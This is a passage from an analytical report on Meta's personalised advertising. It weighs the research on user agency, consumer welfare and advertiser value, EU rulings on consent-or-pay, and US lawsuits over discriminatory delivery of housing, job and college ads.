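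The argument is persuasive about a person acting alone, but people do sometimes compare ads. Gak's participants discussed weight-loss ads with friends and on Reddit, and one used the comments under the ads to ask for scientific evidence. Paired-ad audits and volunteer panels have also found unequal delivery, though they needed money and technical skill. Discussion among users works best for bad ads that somebody has received, since women who never saw the warehouse ad could not tell each other about it.

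*Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* extends the argument from complaints to self-understanding. If personalisation separates people with similar experiences, they may find it harder to make sense of those experiences. Gak's method fits this idea, since the researchers went to a community whose members had already worked out together what was wrong with the ads.

Milano and colleagues propose four ways to restore a shared view. Regulators could make targeting less precise, limit the share of ads that companies may target, ban targeting altogether, or support tools that show people what others receive. They acknowledge that less precise targeting mostly helps privacy, and that a ban would achieve little if platforms still personalised the posts around the ads. Their most useful suggestion for Ann is that platforms publish statistics on how ads are distributed across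 groups. She could learn from these that few women saw warehouse ads, but not that she had missed one herself.

People can have difficulty contesting even the ads they see. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta lacked adequate tools for reporting scam ads, even when users had identified them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, press release, 3 December 2026). The Commission wants people to be able to report large numbers of suspected scams easily. Meta can still respond before any final decision. It has separately committed to make its reporting and complaints systems easier to use (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). That would help people who see illegal ads, but it would not address the lawful ads that people are never shown.

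### Does personalisation reduce agency?

The argument that it does has five premises:

1. People have agency over ads only as far as they can know how a company chooses them, change that choice and contest it.
2. Personalisation depends on data and predictions that people can't inspect.
3. It responds more to what people do, such as clicking, than to what they say they want.
4. It shows people different ads, so they can't easily compare.
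5. Ads chosen without personal data have these problems to a lesser degree.

If all five claims are true, personalisation reduces agency. The claim that people can't inspect the predictions is the best supported, since Meta withholds them even from the advertiser. The claim about comparison is also well supported, if it refers to people without the help of an audit or panel. There is less evidence that platforms put behaviour ahead of stated wishes. Gak's participants felt that their requests had little effect, but nobody measured what the platforms did with those requests.

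The comparison with other ads is the weakest part of the argument. A newspaper reader can't hide an ad or ask the paper to stop printing diet ads, while a Facebook user can at least try. Personalisation may give people more ways to change their ads but make it harder to know how a company chose them or to contest the choice. Better controls might make up for that with weight-loss ads, but they wouldn't help someone who was never shown a job ad.

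Defenders of personalisation can reply that agency also includes getting what one wants. People prefer relevant ads and click on them, so a system that learns from clicks gives them what they want without making them fill in a form. Ng (2025) lists "personalization and self-actualization" and access to free services among the benefits of interest-based advertising.

Click rates are too low to show whether people prefer personalised ads, so researchers need to ask them. Display ads usually have click rates between 0.05% and 0.1%, according to earlier research that Lam and colleagues cite. Gak and colleagues cite a 2009 estimate that behavioural targeting can increase click rates by up to 670%, but even that increase from 0.1% would leave more than 99 of every 100 ads without a click.

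### Swapping people's ads

Lam and colleagues ran an experiment with American Chrome users recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They aimed for a mix of races and genders. Of the 402 people who started, 244 finished. Each installed a browser extension that recorded the ads on the websites they visited.

Participants received their usual ads for the first week. The researchers then paired them at random, and for the second week the extension replaced each person's ads with ones their partner had received. After each week, participants looked at up to 40 of the ads they had seen and rated them as a group from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

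| Average rating | Own ads, week 1 | Partner's ads, week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the ads | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Feeling that the ads represented them | 4.10 | 2.77 |

Both drops were statistically significant. When participants rated ads one at a time, they again preferred their own, rating them 3.72 for interest compared with 2.93 for the others. This is better evidence for personalisation than clicks are, because the researchers asked people directly.

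But participants rated their own ads slightly below neutral for interest. Black participants were an exception, giving theirs an average of 5.0, compared with 3.7 to 3.9 among Asian, Hispanic and white participants. Interest also fell more for women (1.34 points) than for men (0.93), and more for Black participants (1.5) than for white ones (1.06). Only 30 participants were Black, so the figures for them are imprecise. Lam and colleagues still warn that removing all targeting could do the most harm to people whom generic ads tend to overlook.

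The experiment probably overstates how much of the benefit comes from personal data, because the swap also broke any connection between an ad and the page it appeared on, and somebody in Texas could have received an ad for a shop in Ohio. Ads matched to the page and the region, without a personal profile, might have scored better than a stranger's ads did. However, participants still received their usual ads on their phones, which may have weakened the effect of the swap. Lam and colleagues also swapped the combined result of advertisers' targeting and platforms' delivery, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

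After a week of seeing their partner's ads, participants rated those ads 16.9% higher for interest than they had before the swap. Their interest in their own ads fell by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues conclude that much of targeting's success may come from repetition. If so, people prefer personalised ads partly because they have grown used to them, which makes that preference a weaker argument for targeting.

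This result is less certain than the initial drop. Every participant went through the swap, so no group kept its own ads for both weeks. In the statistical model, people's recognition of ads differed significantly between the two weeks, but their interest did not. The experiment was also too short to show whether interest would have kept rising.

### When a click is a symptom

Lam's 244 participants clicked on only 123 ads in two weeks, about one for every two people, so most of what they liked or disliked never showed up as a click. The clicks that platforms record can also be misleading.

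Some of Gak's participants described clicking on weight-loss ads as a symptom of their disorder. One said just seeing such an ad could start to pull her back into old habits, and clicking made it worse. She had learned not to click at all. Gak and colleagues call this kind of engagement "digital self-harm", a term from earlier research. A system that ranks ads by their chance of a click counts these clicks as successes.

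Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem. Gak and colleagues point out that people with eating disorders often value their symptoms, which makes recovery harder. The participant who struggled at 15 might have sincerely asked for diet ads then, but at 25 she found it insulting that they still worked on her. To respect her considered preferences, a platform would weigh a recent request to stop the ads more heavily than an old click, and might refuse to show such ads to teenagers even if they asked for them.

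These studies don't show that people regret most of their clicks. Someone who clicks on an ad for shoes probably wants to look at shoes, and Lam's ratings suggest that people find their own ads more interesting than a stranger's. Clicks are a reasonably good guide to what people want when the ads are for ordinary products, but not when they are for scams, which panel studies found concentrated on a minority of users, because people click on scams after being misled.

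It also fails for job ads that Ann is never shown, because she can neither click on them nor rate them. She could be quite satisfied with the ads she sees and still have lost an opportunity she would have valued more than any of them.

### Consent, payment and less personalised ads

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Meta to get users' consent before it uses personal data from third parties for ads. Meta must also offer an equivalent but less personalised service to people who refuse.

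In November 2023, Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between accepting fully personalised ads and paying a monthly subscription to see no ads. In April 2025, the Commission ruled that this "consent-or-pay" model broke the DMA. It fined Meta €200 million for using the model from November 2023 to November 2024, RTÉ reported.

Meta had by then added a third option, a free service with "less personalised" ads. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis by the European consumer organisation BEUC, explains why this option was hard to find. Users first chose between paying and seeing ads. Those who chose ads then saw a screen telling them that they were "all set", although the choice between personalised and less personalised ads came after it. BEUC thinks it highly likely that the vast majority never reached that choice.

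In June 2025 the European Commission warned Meta that it could face daily fines, after the company said it would make only limited changes. In December, Meta agreed to offer new options from January 2026. The Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes a choice between sharing all one's data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. It says Meta had never offered such a choice before, presumably because the Commission did not consider the earlier version an effective choice. heise's *DMA* quotes a Commission spokesperson who called the announcement "very positive news for consumers".

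BEUC examined the new screens in January and was more critical. Meta had removed the "all set" message, but users still had to choose between paying and seeing ads before they learned about the less personalised option. Meta also carried over each user's previous setting. Since most people had probably never reached the second choice, the screen would usually start with personalised ads selected. Users who wanted to change their choices later would find the two settings under separate tabs, and the personalisation setting was harder to locate.

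The less personalised service also has drawbacks that the personalised one does not. Ad breaks can interrupt browsing, and Meta warns users that they will have limited ability to advertise and earn money from ads. Under joint guidelines from the Commission and Europe's data protection authorities, the two services should not differ in performance, experience or conditions of access. BEUC argues that having less data doesn't force Meta to add breaks. The breaks may help Meta recover some of the revenue it loses on less relevant ads, but they also make refusing personalisation more inconvenient.

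BEUC complains that Meta describes only the benefits of personalised ads and doesn't mention its extensive tracking of users. It also says Meta's description of the data it uses for less personalised ads is too vague to tell whether the company has kept that data to a minimum.

BEUC, which had already filed complaints against Meta, analysed the screens but not how users responded to them. Its claim that the design pushes people towards personalised ads is plausible but untested. Meta could have settled the matter by testing with users whether the screens were neutral, but BEUC says Meta has provided no proof that it did.

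The Commission promised to collect evidence on how many people chose the new option, but BEUC's March 2026 analysis gives no figure. A percentage alone would be hard to interpret. If 5% of users chose less personalised ads, the other 95% might include people who like personalised ads, people who dislike interruptions and people who never reached the screen. Meta could separate these groups by randomly varying the order of the options, the default and the ad breaks.

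BEUC has asked the Commission to impose periodic penalties on Meta where appropriate. A joint action by national consumer authorities was still open in early 2026. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has asked the EU's top court whether companies mislead people by advertising a service as free when they profit from users' data.

Even a screen that presented the choice neutrally would give people only one decision about all their ads. A woman recovering from an eating disorder might want job ads that match her experience and no diet ads, but a single choice wouldn't let her ask for both. Some of Gak's participants suggested more detailed settings, ad blockers that a community would maintain, and warnings that users would write for each other.

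### Switching off relevance for job ads

A narrower proposal is to let people switch off relevance ranking for opportunity ads only. Meta would then use the same figure for everyone eligible to see a job ad, rather than predicting how likely each user was to respond.

In the first warehouse example, Meta's models gave Ann a 0.1% chance of applying. With a bid of $20, the job ad was worth 2 cents and lost to a shoe ad worth 3 cents. If Ann switched off relevance ranking, Meta would instead use the average chance among all eligible people. If that were, say, 0.16%, the job ad would be worth 3.2 cents and she would see it. But a shoe shop that valued her attention at 4 cents would still win, because the switch doesn't affect competition. Meta would also have to apply the switch when it first cuts millions of ads to thousands, or the job ad might never reach the auction.

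This remedy wouldn't require Meta to know or guess anybody's race or sex, as checking an audience for fairness does. It would also let people who distrust the predictions avoid them without giving up personalised ads for everything else.

The main difficulty is that few people may use the switch. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for the warehouse ad, which currently reaches all the men and none of the women. If 100 women used the switch and all then saw the ad, women would still make up only 9% of the audience. Like Meta's Ad Library, the switch would mostly help women who were already looking for such work.

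Meta could reach the others by leaving relevance ranking off unless users turned it on. But a nurse might then see job ads for forklift drivers until she changed the setting, and recruiters would pay to reach more people who weren't interested. Lam's results suggest that women and Black users could lose more than others from poorly matched ads, though that experiment covered ads of all kinds. The effect would also depend on how good the advertised offers were. Black users might see fewer for-profit college ads, while other people might see more ads for expensive loans.

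In the paired-ad audits, Facebook's delivery was still unequal when researchers chose reach as the objective, which gives some reason to doubt that the switch would remove all the skew. But the objective is a setting for advertisers, so the results may not apply to a switch that controlled every prediction about the user.

Users couldn't tell whether a switch to turn off relevance ranking worked, because they still couldn't see which job ads they had missed. Advertisers couldn't tell either, because, as Imana and colleagues note, they can't see Meta's predictions. Meta could test the switch by turning relevance ranking off for a random half of users and publishing how many women and men in each half saw the same job ads.

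## What field experiments and market data say about the benefits

Switching off relevance ranking, for job ads or any others, would also lose whatever benefits it brings. The advertising industry says that everyone gains from it: vendors, especially small ones, find customers cheaply, advertisers waste less money on people who will never buy, platforms earn enough to keep their services free, and users see more useful ads. In *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti reviewed the research behind these claims and concluded that the industry's economic case against regulation is poorly substantiated. The claim about vendors has more support than the others.

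### Customers who would have bought anyway

Suppose a shoe shop spends $1,000 showing an ad to 10,000 people, and 50 of them buy shoes. That is $20 per buyer, but some of the 50 might have bought shoes without seeing the ad. To find out how many, the platform can pick another 10,000 people at random from the same audience and not show them the ad. If 30 of them buy shoes anyway, the ad produced only 20 extra sales, at $50 each. Economists call the 20 extra buyers incremental customers. Counting clicks has the same flaw, and many clicks don't lead to a sale.

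Personalised delivery can make the flaw worse, because the people most likely to buy have often already decided to. Moradi and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang in which ads worked best on people who were already likely to buy, so showing them ads was not a waste in itself. But the ad platform contributed only 4.35% of the profit from the ads and charged the merchant about 8.12% of it.

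Ordinary reports can also give an ad too little credit. Someone may see an ad on Instagram, search for the shop on Google the next day and buy, and the shop may then credit Google. According to PPC Land's *Meta's Suite of Truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact*, Meta says such reports credit 31% of the incremental conversions from its ads to other channels. An experiment that withholds ads at random avoids giving them too much or too little credit.

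### What advertisers lose without purchase data

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind on 70,909 Facebook and Instagram campaigns, run for one week in autumn 2021. All the advertisers wanted sales, which mostly happen on their own websites. Meta can see those sales only through a tracking pixel or similar code. It uses these "offsite" data to learn who buys, and then shows the ad to similar people.

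For each campaign, the researchers took 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget and had Meta look for likely buyers as usual. With another 5% of each, Meta looked for people likely to click, using clicks it can observe without outside data. In both groups, Meta withheld the ad from a random 10% of people and showed them the runner-up in the auction instead. The researchers compared purchases with and without the ad to calculate the number of incremental customers for each method.

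| Advertisers | Cost per incremental customer, seeking buyers | Cost, seeking clicks | Increase | Customers lost per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $38.16 | $49.93 | 31% | 6.2 |
| Smaller spenders | $12.37 | $15.82 | 28% | 17.6 |
| Larger spenders | $74.06 | $103.03 | 39% | 3.8 |

The figures are medians, or calculations from medians. At the median weekly budget of $1,259, losing purchase data would reduce new sales from about 33 to 25. Results varied widely, with a tenth of campaigns paying less than $5.86 per incremental customer and another tenth paying more than $241.95. About 10% of campaigns would have done better by aiming for clicks rather than purchases, perhaps because Meta had found people who would have bought anyway.

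Wernerfelt and colleagues say that losing the data hurts small advertisers most, because they lose far more customers per $1,000 spent. But small advertisers also started with far more, about 81 compared with 14 for larger ones, so their costs rose less in percentage terms. The researchers prefer the absolute figures because each percentage combines two separate medians. Small advertisers paid about a sixth as much per customer as larger ones, which fits the claim that small vendors can find customers cheaply on Meta.

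"Small" means that the advertiser had spent less than about $13,500 on Meta in the previous eight weeks. The main analysis also left out the 63% of campaigns that were on track for fewer than about 50 purchases a week, because Meta's system may not work well with so few. Many of those campaigns probably belonged to the smallest vendors. When Wernerfelt and colleagues included them, the cost per customer rose, but the percentage loss was similar.

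The experiment compares two kinds of personalised delivery, so it doesn't show what advertisers would lose if Meta stopped predicting individual behaviour altogether. Even the version optimised for clicks used models trained partly on purchase data, so losing all such data could cost advertisers more than the experiment found. On the other hand, the researchers had to use a simpler click model than Meta's normal one, which made that version look slightly worse than it should. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but could not block publication over its findings.

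### After Apple's tracking prompt

Wernerfelt and colleagues changed the delivery of only a small part of each campaign while the rest of the market stayed the same, whereas Apple's tracking prompt affected a large part of the market at once. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*, about 80% to 85% of users refused tracking when apps began asking for permission in April 2021.

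Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, studied what followed. Their final data covered 1,221 companies' ad campaigns and 773 online retailers' sales, according to the University of Hamburg's *New insights into data protection and e-commerce* (2025). They compared Meta ads aimed at purchases, which relied on outside data, with ads aimed at clicks, which did not. The click-through rate of the purchase ads fell by 37%.

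They had a good reason to use clicks, despite the problems with that measure. Meta could still see every click on its own apps, but it had lost track of many purchases, so its count of purchases would have fallen even if people had bought just as much.

The researchers then compared retailers that had relied heavily on Meta with those that had relied on it less. Revenue at the more reliant retailers fell 8% to 40% relative to the others, depending on the method, and smaller firms bore most of the loss. In a working paper of the same title, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024) had reported a 39% drop, caused mainly by a loss of new customers rather than repeat ones. The difference by firm size is unsurprising, since small firms got about 60% of their traffic from Meta and large firms about 30%, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

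These are relative losses. Suppose two shops each sell $100,000 of goods a month, and the one that doesn't rely on Meta grows to $150,000. If the other does 20% worse, it still grows to $120,000. Moradi and colleagues point out that the researchers themselves describe the losses as forgone growth. Some of the gap could also come from customers who switched to the less exposed retailers, and these sales would count twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other. Few of the retailers were tiny. In the working paper's sample, which differs from the final one, the median retailer took in about $359,000 a month.

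Advertisers responded by moving money between platforms. Among those most dependent on Meta, Google's share of spending, clicks and impressions rose by roughly five to seven percentage points, while TikTok's did not change. Aridor and colleagues conclude that other platforms were a poor substitute, since firms' revenue stayed down even after they adjusted. This is good evidence that Meta's ads were valuable to these firms and that Meta had considerable power over them.

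The effect on buyers depends partly on which sellers lost revenue. Moradi and colleagues cite a study that found Apple's prompt substantially reduced fraud complaints to American agencies. If some of the lost revenue had been going to dishonest or overpriced sellers, the people who would have bought from them were better off. Neither Aridor's data nor Wernerfelt's include the quality of what people bought.

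### New sales or a rival's sales

A customer one vendor gains through advertising may be a customer another vendor loses. Suppose two shops share 100 shoe buyers a week and make $20 on each pair. If neither advertises, each sells 50 pairs and makes $1,000. An ad costs $200 a week. If only one shop advertises, it sells 70 pairs and makes $1,200 after paying for the ad, while the other sells 30 and makes $600. If both advertise, each sells 50 pairs again but makes only $800.

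Each shop does better by advertising, whatever the other does, yet both would be richer if neither did. Moradi and colleagues suggest that merchants may be in this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma. A randomised experiment would not reveal it. If one shop stopped advertising while the other continued, it would lose 20 customers, so the experiment would correctly show that its ads brought in 20 customers at $10 each. But the total number of shoes sold would be the same with or without ads, and with ads the shops would pay the platform $400 a week.

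Moradi and colleagues admit that there is little evidence on how often this happens with personalised ads. There is some evidence against the idea that ads only shift sales between firms. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Deisenroth and others, who found that when digital ads became less effective in the United States, product prices rose and a few large firms gained market share. This suggests that ads help smaller firms compete and so benefit buyers, although Deisenroth works at Meta.

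### Revenue and free services

Platforms earn a great deal from ads. Meta's total revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Moradi and colleagues put advertising's share of Facebook's revenue at about 97% in 2022. If the same share applied to Meta in 2025, ads brought in about $195 billion.

Meta credits its software with part of the growth. When the company reported its results for the second quarter of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that a new AI recommendation model had produced 5% more ad conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook, according to MediaPost. If revenue rose in proportion, these gains would be worth billions of dollars a year to Meta. But these are company figures, and they don't show how many of the extra conversions would have happened without an ad, or whether the new model changed who saw job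 and housing ads.

It is harder to tell how much of the revenue depends on personal data, and so whether services could stay free without it. The best evidence comes from publishers, meaning websites that sell ad space to others. Moradi and colleagues describe three estimates that differ widely:

- Google switched off tracking cookies for a random group of users, and publishers' average revenue from them fell by 52%.
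- Laub, Miller and Skiera compared 42 million ad impressions across 100 publishers and found that the average price was 24% lower without tracking.
- Marotta found that cookies raised revenue by as little as 4% at one large media company.

Google's experiment has the cleanest design, but it counted only sales through Google's own system, and a publisher that gets a low offer from Google can sell the space elsewhere. A more basic problem with all three is that when only some users are trackable, advertisers can move their money to those users. If nobody were trackable, some of that money would presumably come back.

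The benefit also depends on the type of data. In *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, Laub and colleagues report that publishers gained most from recognising a user at all, and only a little from a record of the user's browsing, which most people consider intrusive. General news sites lost more without tracking than specialist sites did, probably because advertisers can already infer something about the readers of a page about golf.

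On whether free services disappear, Moradi and colleagues stress that the number of apps in Apple's store fell after the tracking prompt but later rose above its earlier level. The evidence from Android is less reassuring. After Europe's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, the rate of new apps entering Google's store fell by 47%. Many of the old apps that vanished had few users and no recent updates, so losing them may not have mattered much. The drop in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the number of successful ones fell about as sharply as the total. The regulation also imposed costs unrelated to ads, so we can't tell from it what a limit on personalised advertising alone would do.

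### Facebook with and without ads

Ads may make a free service worse to use, even if they pay for it. Starting in 2013, Facebook showed no ads in the main feed to a random 0.5% of its users, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the difference.

In March and April 2022, researchers offered users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. Each person received one randomly chosen offer and could accept or refuse it. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that some of those who accepted would get the money. They paid the 113 people who completed the month. From the answers of 53,083 users, the researchers estimated the amount at which half would accept.

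The median value users placed on Facebook was $31.04 a month with ads and $31.95 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Allowing for sampling error, ads could have lowered the median value by as much as $3.06 a month or raised it by as much as $1.25. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site, which may mean that ads bored them or led them to leave the site to shop.

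This is fairly strong evidence that ads are not a heavy burden on the typical user. Even a loss of $3.06 would be less than Meta's average monthly revenue per user at the time, which was $5.12 in Europe and about $16 in the United States and Canada. So most people would probably rather see the ads than pay Meta what it earns from them.

The experiment compared personalised ads with no ads, and nobody in it saw ads chosen without personal data, so it is not evidence that personalisation helps users. The users without ads also used a service that everyone else's ads paid for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Four of the seven researchers worked at Meta, and a fifth, Wernerfelt, had worked there during the research.

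A median can also hide large losses to a minority. The researchers found no significant difference between users grouped by region, time spent on Facebook or length of membership. They did not look separately at people with eating disorders or gambling problems, whom certain ads can seriously harm.

### Worse than a search, better than a random product

Users might still gain if personalised ads showed them good products they wouldn't have found otherwise. Click rates can't show whether this happens. Acquisti argues in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* that a higher click rate mainly shows that people spent less effort searching, and that their overall gain also depends on the price and quality of what they find.

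In *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023) ran two online studies to measure these. They showed people three kinds of product: products from ads targeted at them, competing products from an online search, and products picked at random. Jiang's *Discussion "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"* reports the results of the second study, which covered 493 participants and 2,370 products.

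Prices were on average 25% higher in the targeted ads than in the search results, and vendors with an F rating were significantly more common. Participants found the advertised products more relevant and were more willing to buy them, but mainly because many had already searched for the same products, in which case the ad saved them little effort.

The researchers also estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what it costs. If Ann would pay up to $60 for a pair of shoes, she gains $20 by buying them for $40 after a search and $10 by buying them for $50 through an ad. On this measure, products from targeted ads were better for participants than random products but worse than products found through a search.

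Whether users gain therefore depends on what they would do without the ad. Someone who was going to search anyway may overpay by clicking, while someone who would never have thought of the product could gain even at the higher price. The studies don't establish how many people are in each position, and they rely on what participants said they would buy. They also don't show that targeting raises prices, because vendors with high prices may advertise more, perhaps to make up for ranking poorly in searches.

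Wernerfelt and colleagues found some evidence that many buyers were satisfied. Six months after their experiment, they counted purchases again for one week. Delivery based on purchase data still produced customers at a lower median cost, $112.69 each compared with $154.77 for delivery based on clicks. People who regretted a purchase would be unlikely to come back. But the researchers warn that later ads or habit could also explain this result, and they had no data on the months in between.

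### Gains that leave people out

None of these studies separately covers job, housing or college ads, where missing an ad can do much more harm than missing an offer on shoes.

The same process that saves advertisers money can also skew who sees their ads. Wernerfelt and colleagues explain how Meta improves delivery with a hypothetical advertiser that wants people to like its Facebook Page. If only women like it at first, Meta's model will learn to show the ad mostly to women, which the researchers describe as more efficient for the advertiser and better for users.

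Now suppose the Columbus recruiter has $300 and pays 15 cents for each person who sees the warehouse ad. Men who see it have a 0.2% chance of applying and women a 0.1% chance, and nobody would apply without seeing it. If Meta shows the ad to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the recruiter can expect two male applicants and one female applicant, at a cost of $100 each. If Meta shows it to 2,000 men instead, the recruiter can expect four applicants at $75 each. The cost per applicant falls by a quarter and 1,000 more men hear about the job, but 1,000 women, one of whom could be expected to apply, no longer do.

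An experiment like Wernerfelt's would record the lower cost as a benefit, because it counts incremental customers regardless of who they are. The retailers' revenue in Aridor's data has the same limitation. Ann would probably want as much money as before to give up Facebook, since she doesn't know about the job she missed. A study of the products in her ads would cover the shoes and their price but could not include the warehouse job.

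## What complaints, settlements and rulings have established

People can't complain about a job ad they don't know exists, so journalists, civil-rights groups and government agencies have had to look for the problem. The resulting legal records differ greatly in how much they establish. An allegation is one side's account. A settlement ends a case on agreed terms, without a court deciding whether the allegation was true. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case decides only that it may go ahead. A court or official body makes a finding after weighing the evidence.

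The main American cases over Meta's ads have settled or are still at an early stage, so no trial has tested the evidence in them. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have made findings against Meta, though neither can force it to comply.

### Excluding people by "ethnic affinity"

In 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook and used the platform's settings to exclude people by "ethnic affinity". The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), from a later case, names the categories Facebook offered, including "African American (US)", "Asian American (US)" and four for Hispanic users. Facebook presented them to advertisers as "demographics", although it had inferred them from users' data.

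The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. ProPublica's test showed that Facebook would sell a housing ad that excluded people by a close substitute for race. The test didn't show how many landlords excluded people this way, and it covered only targeting, since ProPublica itself chose whom to exclude.

Civil-rights organisations sued, and the 2019 settlement restricted how advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could select people, but left delivery to Facebook.

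The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) went further by challenging delivery. It charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019, according to RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept. Of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*. The Justice Department later wrote that HUD's investigation had found violations in Facebook's targeting options, its tools for finding similar people and its delivery system. HUD was both investigator and accuser, so its findings were not an independent verdict. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, and HUD then referred the case to the Justice Department.

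### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The lawsuit was the department's first to allege algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act.

The department alleged disparate treatment, saying that Meta intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on those traits. It also alleged disparate impact, saying that the algorithms affected users differently depending on their group, which would matter even if Meta had not intended this.

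The government had also run its own tests. According to the Equal Rights Center, it sent 150 housing ads to people living near two towns, one 60% Black and the other 90% white. The people eligible to see the ads were similar in income, sex, age and location. Ads for homes in the mostly white town still went disproportionately to white users, and ads for homes in the mostly Black town went disproportionately to Black users. Further tests indicated that people's expressed interest in living in one of the towns did not explain the difference.

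If that is right, the government addressed an explanation that the audits of job ads could not rule out. But this is the government's account of its own evidence, and Meta settled before a court could examine it.

Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022. It also agreed to build the system that became VRS, so that the audience of a housing ad would more closely match the people eligible to see it. If the department had judged the new system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the case would have gone ahead in court. Meta also had to notify the department before adding targeting options, and to give an outside reviewer the information needed to check its compliance.

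The civil penalty was $115,054, the most the Act allowed. Meta took in that much revenue about every 18 seconds in 2025, so the settlement mattered because of the changes to Meta's software.

The court approved the terms of the agreement on 27 June 2022, six days after the lawsuit began. *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the Justice Department's official summary of the case, describes this as a "final judgment", although the judge had held no trial.

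In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that the two sides had agreed numerical targets for VRS and chosen the consultancy Guidehouse as the reviewer. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, and updated the last one that December. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026.

In announcing the settlement, the Justice Department mentioned only housing ads, and Meta extended VRS to job and credit ads later. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, describes the settlement as broader than it was, writing that Meta agreed to a system for all three.

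### The case over college ads

The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights organisation in Washington, D.C., sued Meta on 11 February 2025, alleging that it steered for-profit colleges' ads towards Black users and public colleges' ads towards white users. The organisation relied mainly on the experiments by Imana's team. Brody, who led the legal team that developed the case, calls it the first to challenge discrimination by Meta in education ads.

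The Center sued in a local court under two local laws. The first, the D.C. Human Rights Act, bars businesses that serve the public from denying anyone "full and equal enjoyment" of their services wholly or partly because of the person's actual or perceived race. The rule applies even to businesses that have no premises or charge no money. The Center argues that personalised ads are one of the services Meta provides, and that users give their data in exchange.

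The second law, the D.C. Consumer Protection Procedures Act, forbids unfair or deceptive trade practices, whether or not they mislead anyone. Courts in the District have held that a business can violate this law by violating another in its dealings with consumers. The Center could therefore argue that racial discrimination was an unfair trade practice.

The complaint alleged discrimination through disparate treatment, claiming that Meta decides who sees college ads at least partly by race or by proxies for it. It also alleged disparate impact, in case the court saw the delivery system as neutral.

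The Center supported the first version by describing what Meta can learn about a person's race. Users post photos and join groups with names such as "Black Professional Men, Inc." Meta's tracking pixel on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, also recorded clicks about students' ethnicity. These examples show that Meta had the means to infer race, but the Center would need Meta's internal records to prove that its delivery models did so.

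The Center also cited a second ProPublica investigation, from 2019, into real ads whose buyers had not selected by gender. An ad from Dolese Bros., a construction and supply company, reached 20,000 people, 87% of whom were men. The audience for an internship ad from the Muslim Public Affairs Council was 73% male, even though far more women than men apply for the programme. The internship result suggests that delivery does not simply follow interest. But ProPublica had no second ad for comparison, so stronger competition for women's attention could explain the result.

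The Center's other claim was deception. Meta tells users that it picks the ads most relevant and valuable to them. The Center says this misleads Black users because Meta doesn't tell them that race affects which college ads they get.

The Center asked the court to declare that Meta had broken both laws, to order it to stop, and to award damages, including punitive damages.

### Why the judge let the case continue

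On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected all of Meta's arguments for dismissing the case, in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would plausibly amount to a breach of the law.

Meta first argued that the Center had not identified any consumers who could have sued for themselves. Williams replied that it had identified a class, Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District, and that the consumer law lets public-interest organisations sue on behalf of such a class. This solves part of Ann's problem, because under a law like this an organisation can go to court for people who don't know what they missed.

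Meta also objected that the Center had no facts about how many Black users in the District, if any, had received the ads. Williams could decide who could sue without resolving that, but the evidence is missing. Imana's team mainly used voters from North Carolina, and the Center offered only general figures for the District, such as the 3,403 residents who applied to colleges through the Common App, a shared admissions website, in 2023–24. The Center would presumably need Meta's own delivery records to show who received the ads there.

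Next, Meta argued that the Center had used the wrong part of the Human Rights Act. It wanted the court to apply a clause specific to advertising, which forbids publishing an ad that indicates a business will refuse to serve someone. The claim would fail under that clause. Williams found that the clause didn't fit, because the Center was complaining about who received the college ads, not what they said.

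Meta then argued that the Center had alleged neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams wrote that a plaintiff must point to a specific practice and connect it to the disparity, and that the Center had done so by attributing the disparity to the delivery algorithm. She did not decide whether Meta could justify the disparity. According to Brody, Meta says it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies will even out at scale, an argument it can still support with evidence.

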